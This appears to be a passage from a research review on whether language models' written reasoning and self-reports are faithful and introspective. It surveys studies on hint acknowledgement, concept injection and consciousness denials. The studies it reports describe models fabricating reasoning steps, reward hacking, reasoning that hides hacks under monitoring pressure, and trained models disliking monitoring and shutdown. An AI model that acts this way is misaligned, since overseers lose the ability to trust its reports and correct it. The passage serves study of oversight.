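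The case is also not an example of unconscious monitoring, because adding 36 and 59 is object-level work in Nelson and Narens's terms. People in the parity and building sticks experiments keep track of how well a method has been working and switch to another, but nothing in this example does either. The case is closer to that of a person who can't say how her memory produced 21 from 3 × 7.

This one conversation with a 2024 model shows that a fluent explanation can be wrong. It doesn't show how often that happens, or that models cannot report their internal processes. ACT-R's rules cannot read its utilities at all, but attention layers give a language model a possible route from an earlier calculation to a later explanation. Experimenters can test for such a route by altering a model's internal state and asking the model about it.

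### Reasoning that comes before the answer

Many models write out their reasoning, or *chain of thought*, before they answer. Unlike an explanation given afterwards, these written steps become part of the text the model uses to produce its answer. For example, a model that has written "carry the 1" can use that 1 in the next step. Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its answer.

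Lindsey and colleagues traced both faithful and unfaithful reasoning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To find the square root of 0.64, the model wrote that the square root of 64 is 8, and their trace of its internal computation showed it computing this. A harder problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model cannot calculate directly. In one version, it wrote that it had used a calculator it didn't have, and the researchers found no sign of a real calculation.

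In another version, the user claimed to have worked out that the final answer was 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5. The graph showed that the model divided 4 by 5 to get 0.8, then presented 0.8 as the cosine. The true value is about 0.755, so a reader could easily mistake 0.8 for a rough calculation. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model changed its reasoning to reach the new one. A suggested answer did not have this effect on the square root problem.

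Researchers can run this last test without any tracing by adding a hint to a question, seeing whether the model's answer changes, and checking whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. They can give the model the same question with and without the hint. Nisbett and Wilson had to compare groups of people, because a person can hear a question for the first time only once.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues tested whether models' explanations mention what influenced their answers. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions, sometimes after examples in which the right answer was always (A), or with a remark that the user favoured a certain answer. These cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers reviewed 426 explanations for answers that followed a cue, and only one mentioned the cue.

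Those models lacked the extensive training in step-by-step reasoning that later ones received. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested two models that had it. The hints included a professor's opinion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata and a message offering an answer obtained through unauthorised access. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39%. The order reversed for the unauthorised access hint, which Claude mentioned 41% of the time and R1 19%. A model's average is therefore a poor guide to how often it will mention a particular kind of influence.

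### What counts as mentioning a hint

*Lie to Me* (2026) applied similar hints to newer models and scored the written reasoning in two ways, once with a Claude Sonnet model as the judge and once with an automatic search for certain patterns of words. These were the shares of hint-influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint:

| Type of hint | Cases | Model as judge | Word search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
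| Consistency | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unethical | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

If both methods scored the same cases, the overall rates are about 70% and 83%. The scoring method also changes how the types of hint rank. Sycophancy hints, which appeal to somebody's opinion, have the second-lowest rate according to the judge and the highest according to the word search. A word search can count "the professor suggests B" as an acknowledgement even if the reasoning then presents B as an independent conclusion. The judge may make mistakes too, but it can at least take account of the difference between mentioning a hint and relying on it.

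The rates also vary a lot between models. According to the judge, GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged consistency hints in 16.7% of cases and Step-3.5-Flash in 13.9%. The overall rates are higher than those of Chen and colleagues, but the models and scoring were different, so this is not good evidence that written reasoning has become more faithful.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) used a word search to measure how often models acknowledged hints in medical questions. The search agreed perfectly with human judgements in spot checks, which suggests that it accurately detected whether explanations mentioned the hint. However, mentioning the hint does not show that an explanation described its role correctly.

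A model can also give different answers to the same question on different runs, so some switches to a hinted answer may be due to chance, a problem the detergent study shared. Suppose a model switches to the hinted answer on 30 questions after a hint is added, and 6 of those switches would have happened anyway. If its reasoning mentions the hint in 12 of the 30 cases, the apparent rate is 40%. But the hint caused only 24 of the switches, and if all 12 mentions are among those, the real rate is 50%.

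Written steps can be accurate even when they leave out a real influence. A hint might make the model more likely to write an argument for B, and that argument might then lead to B. The reasoning would leave out why the model produced this argument, but it would correctly show the steps that led to the answer. *Telling Just What We Know* draws the same distinction for people, between a decision process and its causes. The cosine example is worse because the model worked backwards from the answer but wrote its steps as if it had worked forwards.

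### When training changes what the reasoning mentions

Written reasoning can be useful evidence even if it is incomplete. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, examined *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the intended task, such as by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. A second model that read the reasoning of OpenAI's o3-mini could detect reward hacking far better than one that saw only its actions and outputs, so the reasoning must have contained information about the shortcuts that the actions and outputs did not reveal.

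That can change if training puts pressure on the reasoning itself. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the grading process could see the model's reasoning. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

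The fall in hacking-related words exaggerates how many hacks the model left unmentioned. Suppose the model hacked 100 times at the start and left 11 of those hacks unmentioned. If the 26% increase in signs of hacking means that it hacked 126 times at the end, it left about 46 unmentioned. The number of hacks it mentioned would then have fallen from 89 to about 80, a drop of only about 10%. The model probably still referred to most of its hacks, but in fewer or different words.

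Pressure on the reasoning is the most likely cause of the decline in mentions of hacking. In a similar run by Google, where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process, mentions stayed roughly constant. If the decline had happened only because hacking became routine and took less working out, mentions would probably have fallen in that run too. With only two runs to compare, though, chance remains a possible explanation.

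The children in Siegler and Stern's study might have kept quiet about a shortcut out of embarrassment. The mismatch between what the model says and what it does can be explained without embarrassment or an intention to hide anything, because the training made some words less likely without making the behaviour less likely.

Training can also have this effect in other ways. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes models trained with a *KL penalty*, which discourages a model's token probabilities from moving too far from their values before that training. The models learned to hack, but their reasoning described genuine attempts to solve the problem. Perhaps the penalty preserved the kind of reasoning they used to write, while the reward for hacking changed their solutions. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026)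 identifies flawed rewards as another cause of less informative reasoning. It also cites work suggesting that training on the final output can affect the reasoning because the same model writes both.

Training can also make reasoning more informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards reasoning for its *mutual information* with the model's output, which is how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output:

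mutual information = uncertainty before reading − uncertainty after reading

If four answers are equally likely beforehand, the uncertainty is 2 bits, and reasoning that leaves only one possible answer provides both bits. Bakker and Anwar tested the method on three models whose earlier training had made their reasoning less informative, and the reasoning improved in all three. In models without this damage, the method made unsafe responses easier to predict from the reasoning.

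This is useful for predicting what a model will do, but it isn't the same as correctly describing how the model does it. If, before answering, Claude 3.5 Haiku had written its account of carrying the 1, a reader could have predicted the answer, 95, with certainty. The account would have had the highest possible mutual information with the answer, even if the model had still gotten the tens digit from its estimate.

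### Reasoning that is never written down

Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 without writing any steps. The more steps a model can do without writing them, the less its written reasoning has to contain. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, studied this ability and *controllability*, the extent to which a model can control what its written reasoning contains.

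The ability to reason without writing improved as the underlying models got better at predicting text, which researchers measure with *perplexity*. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so lower is better. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gathers further evidence that models with lower perplexity tend to be better at solving problems without written steps. OpenAI found that some architectural changes also increase this ability, while reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text written by other models can increase controllability.

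Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older Google model, still scores higher on controllability than all current models, so controllability does not always rise with each new model. Nobody knew how controllable Gemini 3.1 Pro was when it came out, because the test did not exist yet.

OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable, but describes both measures as imperfect. The measures show what a model can do, not what it usually does. A model that could solve a problem without writing may still write out every step, and one that can control its reasoning when told to may not do so otherwise. The findings matter most for interpreting a missing step. If a model cannot solve a problem without writing, its written reasoning must contain at least some of the work. If it can, a step's absence from the written reasoning is only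 weak evidence that the model skipped it.

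## Whether language models can monitor and report their internal states

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets a standard for introspection that Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 would probably fail. A model's description of its own state must meet four criteria:

1. *Accuracy*: the description is true.
2. *Grounding*: the description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a language model only because its training taught it to is accurate but not grounded.
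3. *Internality*: this influence does not pass through the model's own output. A model that rereads its replies, sees that they keep mentioning the sea and infers that something is making it think of the sea does not meet this criterion.
4. *Metacognitive representation*: the model registers something about the state before describing it, instead of turning the state directly into words.

The fourth criterion, a metacognitive representation, is the hardest to test. Suppose a researcher stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model may answer "I am thinking about love" simply because "love" has become the likeliest word to follow "about". This answer could meet the first three criteria even if the model recognised nothing before producing the word. Lindsey therefore asks models whether they notice an unexpected thought, because a tendency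 to say "love" does not by itself produce a "yes". Lindsey acknowledges that this is only indirect evidence of a metacognitive representation.

### Injecting a concept

Researchers usually don't know what state a model is in, so Lindsey created the state. The method, called *concept injection*, works as follows:

1. Ask the model "Tell me about bread" and record its *activations*, the numbers it computes at a chosen layer, just before it replies.
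2. Do the same for many other words and subtract their average. The remaining list of numbers is a *concept vector* for bread.
3. Tell the model that a researcher may inject "thoughts" into its mind on some trials.
4. Multiply the vector by a chosen strength and add it to the model's activations while the model reads the question and replies.
5. Ask whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.

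The text never mentions the concept (bread, for example), so a model that reliably identifies it must be using its altered activations. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported a thought before naming the concept, and named it correctly. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when concept vectors were added at the best layer and strength. The same vectors did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to say "yes" to unrelated questions, so they did not simply make it more agreeable.

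Failures were more common than successes. In one failure, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting a thought but added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". Opus 4.1 did much worse when Lindsey did not explain the experiment and asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual. Just two of 50 replies then suggested that it had recognised the concept.

Other researchers have tried the method on models that anyone can download. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used two large text models and 821 concepts. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, used six models that process both images and text. They showed each model a blank grey picture during the injection and counted a trial as a success only if the model did not also claim to see the concept.

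| Model | Reported an injection | Reported it and named the concept | False alarms | Study |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | – | about 20% | 0 in 100 | Lindsey |
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 in 30 | Lederman and Mahowald |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 in 50 | Lederman and Mahowald |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.7% | 34.7% | 3 in 972 | Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 28.0% | 10.0% | 0 in 51 | Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues |
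| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.7% | 1.3% | 0 in 151 | Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.3% | 4.7% | 0 in 151 | Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30.0% | 6.7% | 28 in 151 | Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8.7% | 0.7% | 150 in 151 | Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues |

These figures can't be used to rank the models because the prompts and scoring differed. Lederman and Mahowald's rates are also for the best layer and exclude incoherent replies. But a "yes" from InternVL3.5-8B is very little evidence of an injected thought, because the model falsely reported one for every picture of an object, often naming an association such as "ripe" for an apple.

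Even Gemma often misidentified where a concept came from. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues doubled the strength of the injection, Gemma reported *seeing* the absent object in 51% of trials, up from 22.7%. When the picture showed a real object, Gemma's success rate fell from 34.7% to 2.7%.

### Noticing that something is wrong but not what

Lederman and Mahowald argue that models detect that something has happened without detecting what. Qwen3-235B named the wrong concept 4,733 times, and about three-quarters of those answers were "apple". If it had partly recognised the concepts, its wrong answers should have been related to them. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people may notice a real effect and then make up a cause for it.

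Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues' results for Gemma count against the view that a model names the right concept only because the vector makes it more likely to say that word. With the same injection, Gemma named the exact concept on 31.3% of trials when asked about injected thoughts, but on only 3.3% when asked for the first word that came to mind. If the vector only made the word more likely, it should have done so for both questions, although the wording of a question can change how strongly a vector affects the answer.

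A tendency to agree with strange suggestions probably also inflates Qwen's detection rate. At one layer and strength where it detected injections well, it answered "yes" on 29% of trials when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and on 16% when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered "yes" more often about injected thoughts, so Lederman and Mahowald still conclude that it detects something.

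### Altered activations or just an odd situation?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that Lindsey's experiment cannot distinguish a model that detects that someone has altered its activations from one that detects only that something unusual is going on. Both are true on every injected trial, so a model that detects only the second could still get every answer right.

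Singh and colleagues therefore added "gaslight" trials, in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept but the experimenters leave its activations unchanged. Gemma 3 27B reported an injection on 10.9% of the trials that had one, 48.5% of the gaslight trials, and none of the ordinary control trials. This result alone does not show that the model's reports are unreliable, because "a thought was injected" is a reasonable answer from a model told that it cannot stop thinking about bread, when the only alternative is that nothing happened.

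The fairer test also let models answer that someone had manipulated the prompt. With one wording of the instructions, Llama 3.1 70B answered as follows:

| What happened | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injection | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Gaslight prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

When the model reported interference, it attributed it to an injection rather than the prompt 52% of the time after a real injection and 38% of the time after a gaslight prompt. This difference is weak evidence that the model can tell the two apart, because the results varied a lot between concepts and Singh and colleagues had picked the layer and strength at which the model did best.

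They could not test Claude Opus 4.1 in this way, because only Anthropic can alter its activations. They also accept that a model might monitor its own state without knowing what caused that state. They conclude that success in Lindsey's task is not enough to establish introspection, a weaker claim than saying that models cannot introspect.

Singh and colleagues also require a *second-order* representation, meaning an internal state that is about another internal state. A program might print "my activations were altered" whenever its activations exceed a certain size. Its reports could be accurate and would depend on the right cause, but the program would not need to represent its activations as activations. Carruthers and Williams similarly say that metacognition in animals must be about another mental process.

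### Gates and routers

Zou, Sun and colleagues designed a task that avoids several of these problems in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (2026). A model sees ten labelled words, and the researchers add a concept vector at one of them or leave all ten alone. The model must answer with the label of the altered word or with "none". Only its first token counts, so it cannot infer the answer from text it has already written. A general tendency to say "yes" would also not help it choose the right word.

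Gemma 3 12B averaged 66% across six sets of labels, Qwen3 4B 54% and Llama 3.1 8B 44%, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten words. On trials without an injection, they correctly answered "none" 88%, 89% and 63% of the time, respectively. Some of the individual results were very poor. For example, with the digits in shuffled order, Llama gave a false alarm on 87% of the trials without an injection.

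Zou and colleagues then looked for the parts of the models that produce these answers. Each attention layer contains several *heads*, which carry different information between tokens. The researchers ran a model on the same text with and without an injection and copied the output of selected heads from one run into the other. They found two groups:

- *Gate heads*, in the middle layers, affect whether the model reports a location at all. Restoring their normal output made the model answer "none" much more often, even when other heads still carried the location.
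- *Router heads*, of which each model has one or two in a later layer, affect which location it reports. When the gate output came from an injection at one word and the router output from an injection at another, the models named the router's word on 38% to 40% of trials and the gate's word on 3% to 5%.

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found a similar arrangement in Gemma 3 27B using a different method. Some of the model's internal features produce "no" by default, and other features suppress them in response to an injection. This default seems to come from later training. Before that training, Gemma reported an injection on about 40% of trials whether or not there had been one. Another model, OLMo, first distinguished trials with an injection from those without one during training on pairs of better and worse answers.

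Zou and colleagues' task largely answers the objections about agreeableness and about models reading their own output, and partly answers the objection about odd text. When the researchers wrote the concept word into the list instead of injecting its vector, the models located the word at most 11% of the time. But the models never had to distinguish an altered activation from a gaslight prompt, which is Singh and colleagues' main test.

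Zou and colleagues also argue that the models are not just detecting any disturbance, because random vectors of the same size produced no more reports than no injection. However, the researchers had selected the concepts that the models located best, so they were comparing some of the most detectable concepts with typical random vectors.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) give another reason for doubt in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*. They added a vector to one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which sentence they had altered. Half of the vectors represented concepts and half were random. The model was right 89.6% of the time, so even if it located every concept vector, it must also have located at least 79% of the random ones. The task was easier in some ways, because they altered every word of the sentence and did not allow "none" as an answer, but the result shows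 that a model can locate a disturbance that has no particular meaning.

Zou and colleagues think that detecting a disturbance can be the first stage of introspection rather than an alternative to it. They regard the gate as indirect evidence that the models meet Lindsey's fourth criterion, because information about location is not enough to produce a report. But many simple detectors also have a separate stage that determines whether the alarm sounds. The gate shows that the models do not translate the disturbance directly into an answer, but it does not show that anything in them represents the disturbance as a fact about their own processing.

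### Predicting one's own answers

Concept injection tests whether models notice an artificial disturbance. Another approach is to ask whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than other models can. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, built a set of tests called Introspect-Bench for this purpose. Models have to answer without writing out any reasoning:

- Predict a given word, from the first to the tenth, of the reply they would give to a prompt. The highest score was 60.4%, by Llama 3.3 70B.
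- Predict which option they would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it.
- Work out which of five versions of a question produced a given reply. The highest score was 60.7%, by Grok 4.1 Fast, when guessing would give 20%.
- Recover a secret word from clues that another copy of the same model wrote. Every model scored above 90%, so this test reveals little about differences between them.

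The most direct test of privileged access compares each model's predictions about itself with other models' predictions about it. Models predicted themselves better (*p* = .021), but they were compared with the average of the other models, which a model can beat without beating the best outside predictor. The other models also had no record of how the model they were predicting usually behaves, like observers who read a description of an experiment but never watch the participant.

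*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a stricter comparison by Felix Binder and colleagues. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first one's behaviour. The first model's predictions were still more accurate, so it probably used information that the second lacked.

Even a model that can predict its own reply may not be monitoring its internal states. To predict the second word, it could begin computing the reply and read off the word. Singh and colleagues accept that this would be privileged access, but that it would not involve one state representing another. Moran similarly thinks people can say what they believe about the weather by thinking about the weather.

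Naphade and colleagues use the ethical dilemmas to make a stronger claim, that GPT-5.2 has access to its long-term behaviour. When they asked the model to predict its choice, its predictions were much closer than its immediate answers to the choices it made after reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the request made it consider the dilemma more carefully. Their analysis of Qwen3 32B supports this, because the request spread that model's attention more widely over the text, which they suggest leads to a broader analysis.

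In other tests, models had no advantage in reporting on themselves. Siyuan Song and colleagues found that a model's stated judgements about grammar matched the probabilities it assigns to sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities. In another study, models predicted their own *temperature* (the setting that controls how random their word choices are) no better than they predicted other models'. Consistent with these results, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that privileged access is possible on some tasks but not reliable.

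### Monitoring that guides behaviour without a report

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) provides the clearest parallel with people who cannot report what guides their choices. The researchers trained a model to make choices for 100 fictional characters, such as choosing a washing machine for Gregor Samsa. Each character had random weights for five features, such as price and noise, and the training text never stated these weights. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model how much each feature mattered.

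| Stage of training | Choices with intended weights | Reports with weights fitted to choices |
|---|---:|---:|
| Earlier | .82 | .25 |
| Later | .92 | .83 |

At the earlier stage, the model's choices already followed the weights closely, but its reports barely reflected them. The reports later became accurate, although nobody had trained the model to report the weights. The model could not have worked out the weights by rereading its choices, because those were in other conversations.

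Atkinson and colleagues then measured how much a model's choices and reports depended on the same parts of the model. The similarity was .34 in models that reported accurately and .08 in those that didn't. A smaller model that normally reported badly did much better when only roughly the first quarter to half of its layers could learn the weights. The weights may have to be stored early enough for the parts of the model that produce reports to use them. This is close to ACT-R's explanation for people, in which a number guides choice but has no connection to speech.

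However, a weight for noise is a preference, not a record of how well the model has been doing. A signal of whether the model knows an answer would be closer to human monitoring. Lindsey cites evidence that models can estimate their own knowledge to some extent, and research identifying circuits involved in distinguishing known from unknown people and things. If such a circuit determines whether a model answers or says that it doesn't know, its function is similar to that of the feeling of knowing. But "I don't know" is itself a report, so this would not show that the model monitors itself without reporting it.

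Researchers have also trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, to find signs of confidence in a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Rubin and colleagues found that early in OLMo's training, a probe could identify the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were no better than guesses. A probe was right 37.2% of the time even before training, when the network had random connections and could not have learned to monitor anything.

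Lederman and Mahowald found a signal that is closer to an unreported judgement. When a model denied detecting an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in its middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than on normal trials, and later layers reversed this increase. Injections lowered the ratio on ordinary questions whose answer was "no". A large increase in the ratio can still leave "no" strongly favoured, as when it rises from one in a million to one in a thousand. The researchers did not test whether the signal affected anything else the model did, so it may be monitoring that does not guide behaviour.

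In 2025 Li Ji-An and colleagues claimed that models can monitor and control their activations. They gave models sentences with labels calculated from their own activations, such as how strongly the activations indicated an ethical violation. The models learned to predict the labels of new sentences. They could also, to some extent, shift their activations in a requested direction.

Singh and colleagues found that the models did not need access to their activations to predict the labels. When the labels were related to the sentences' meaning, a model could learn that relationship from the examples. When the researchers removed the relationship by shuffling the data used to calculate the labels, accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label. For another kind of label, probes given only the input words did at least as well as the models. The original success is therefore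 no longer evidence that models can access their activations. Failure on the shuffled labels does not prove that they lack access, however, since even a good monitor might not track an arbitrary pattern in thousands of numbers. The models' apparent control over their activations has a similar explanation, because a model can change its activations by changing the meaning of what it writes.

Lindsey provides better evidence that a model uses information about an earlier state. Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into one of Opus 4.1's replies, and the model reported that the word was an accident. When Lindsey also injected the vector for bread into the activations before that word, the model accepted the word as intentional. The text was the same both times, so the model must have used its earlier activations. But the model stated its conclusion, so the experiment shows monitoring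 with a report.

Researchers could look for the kind of monitoring studied in the building sticks experiments by giving a model a series of problems in which one method usually works. They would look for an internal signal that follows the success rate, alter it and see whether the model changes method. They could then ask the model which method had been working better. The model could still read the results of earlier problems in the text, so a correct answer would be much less informative than a wrong answer from a model whose choices had followed the signal.

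### Claims and denials of consciousness

Researchers can check a model's report of an injected concept because they know what they injected. They have no comparable way to check a model's report about whether it is conscious, and its training may have determined the answer.

DeTure (2026), in *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, tested whether 115 models would deny having preferences or experience, using about 40 conversations with each. In each conversation, the model chose a creative writing prompt "purely for your own enjoyment", responded to it, and then described and rated what its thinking had been like. Another language model judged the first and last replies, scoring a denial as one point and a hedge as half a point.

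In DeTure's paper, subtitled *Measuring Trained Denial in 115 AI Models*, models denied having preferences in 11.4% of conversations and denied experience in 18.0%, and 84 of the 115 models seldom did either. The rates differed widely between companies. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models made denials 82% to 95% of the time at both stages, while Meta's Llama models almost never did. Companies train their models on much of the same human writing, so differences this large probably come from later training. But DeTure did not observe that training, and the results cannot show whether a company intended to produce denials or got them as a side effect.

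The scoring also reflects a view of what a good answer is. A model that says nobody knows whether it has experiences gets half a point for denial, although this may be the most accurate answer. GPT-5.1 denied having preferences in 5% of conversations and denied having experiences in 85%, which DeTure treats as engaging first and recanting later. But the two answers are consistent, since a system could have preferences, in the sense of reliably choosing some things over others, without experiencing anything.

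DeTure found that denial at the first stage strongly predicted denial at the last. This may mostly reflect differences between models. Seven models often gave denials at both stages, and with 40 conversations each, they could account for up to 280 of the 298 conversations with both denials.

DeTure also argues that models that deny having preferences reveal an interest in consciousness through the prompts they choose, which often concern thresholds, archives and erasure. The evidence is a language model's reading of 100 prompts from conversations in which models made such denials. Without the same analysis of prompts from other conversations, it is unclear whether these themes are specific to models that deny having preferences or common in all such writing.

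Training can just as easily make models affirm that they are conscious. In an experiment described in *When AI Says It Feels* (2026), James Chua and colleagues trained models on text containing claims of consciousness. The models then expressed sadness about being shut down and a dislike of having their reasoning monitored, although the text mentioned neither. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) instead identifies the direction in a model's activations that separates affirmations of consciousness from denials, and uses it to induce affirmations.

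*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) explains why such a direction isn't necessarily the model's own belief about whether it is conscious. If altering a representation changes what a model says about itself, the statement depends on that representation, but the representation may not depend on the state being described.

How much a denial reveals depends on how much likelier it is from a model that lacks consciousness than from one that has it:

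strength of evidence = chance of a denial if not conscious / chance of a denial if conscious

If training makes a model deny consciousness 95% of the time whether or not it is conscious, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the denial should not change anyone's mind. The same is true of an affirmation from a model that learned to talk about itself from the writing of conscious people. Either answer could be evidence only if researchers had some reason to think that the model's state affected its answer.

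Macar and colleagues' experiments, in which the researchers knew whether they had injected a concept, show how much trained reluctance can reduce a model's correct reports. With a fairly weak injection, Gemma 3 27B detected 10.8% of injected concepts and gave no false alarms. After the researchers removed the direction in its activations that makes it refuse requests, it detected 63.8%, with false alarms on 7.3% of trials without an injection. Training models to affirm that they have thoughts and internal states also increased correct detections.

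If half of all trials include an injection, a "no" from the ordinary model still leaves a 47% chance that there was one, so the denial is almost no evidence. After the change, that chance falls to 28%, and a "yes" is right about 90% of the time. Macar and colleagues could calculate these error rates because they controlled when an injection took place. Nobody can do the same for reports of consciousness, because there is no set of trials in which a model is known to be conscious on some and not on others.
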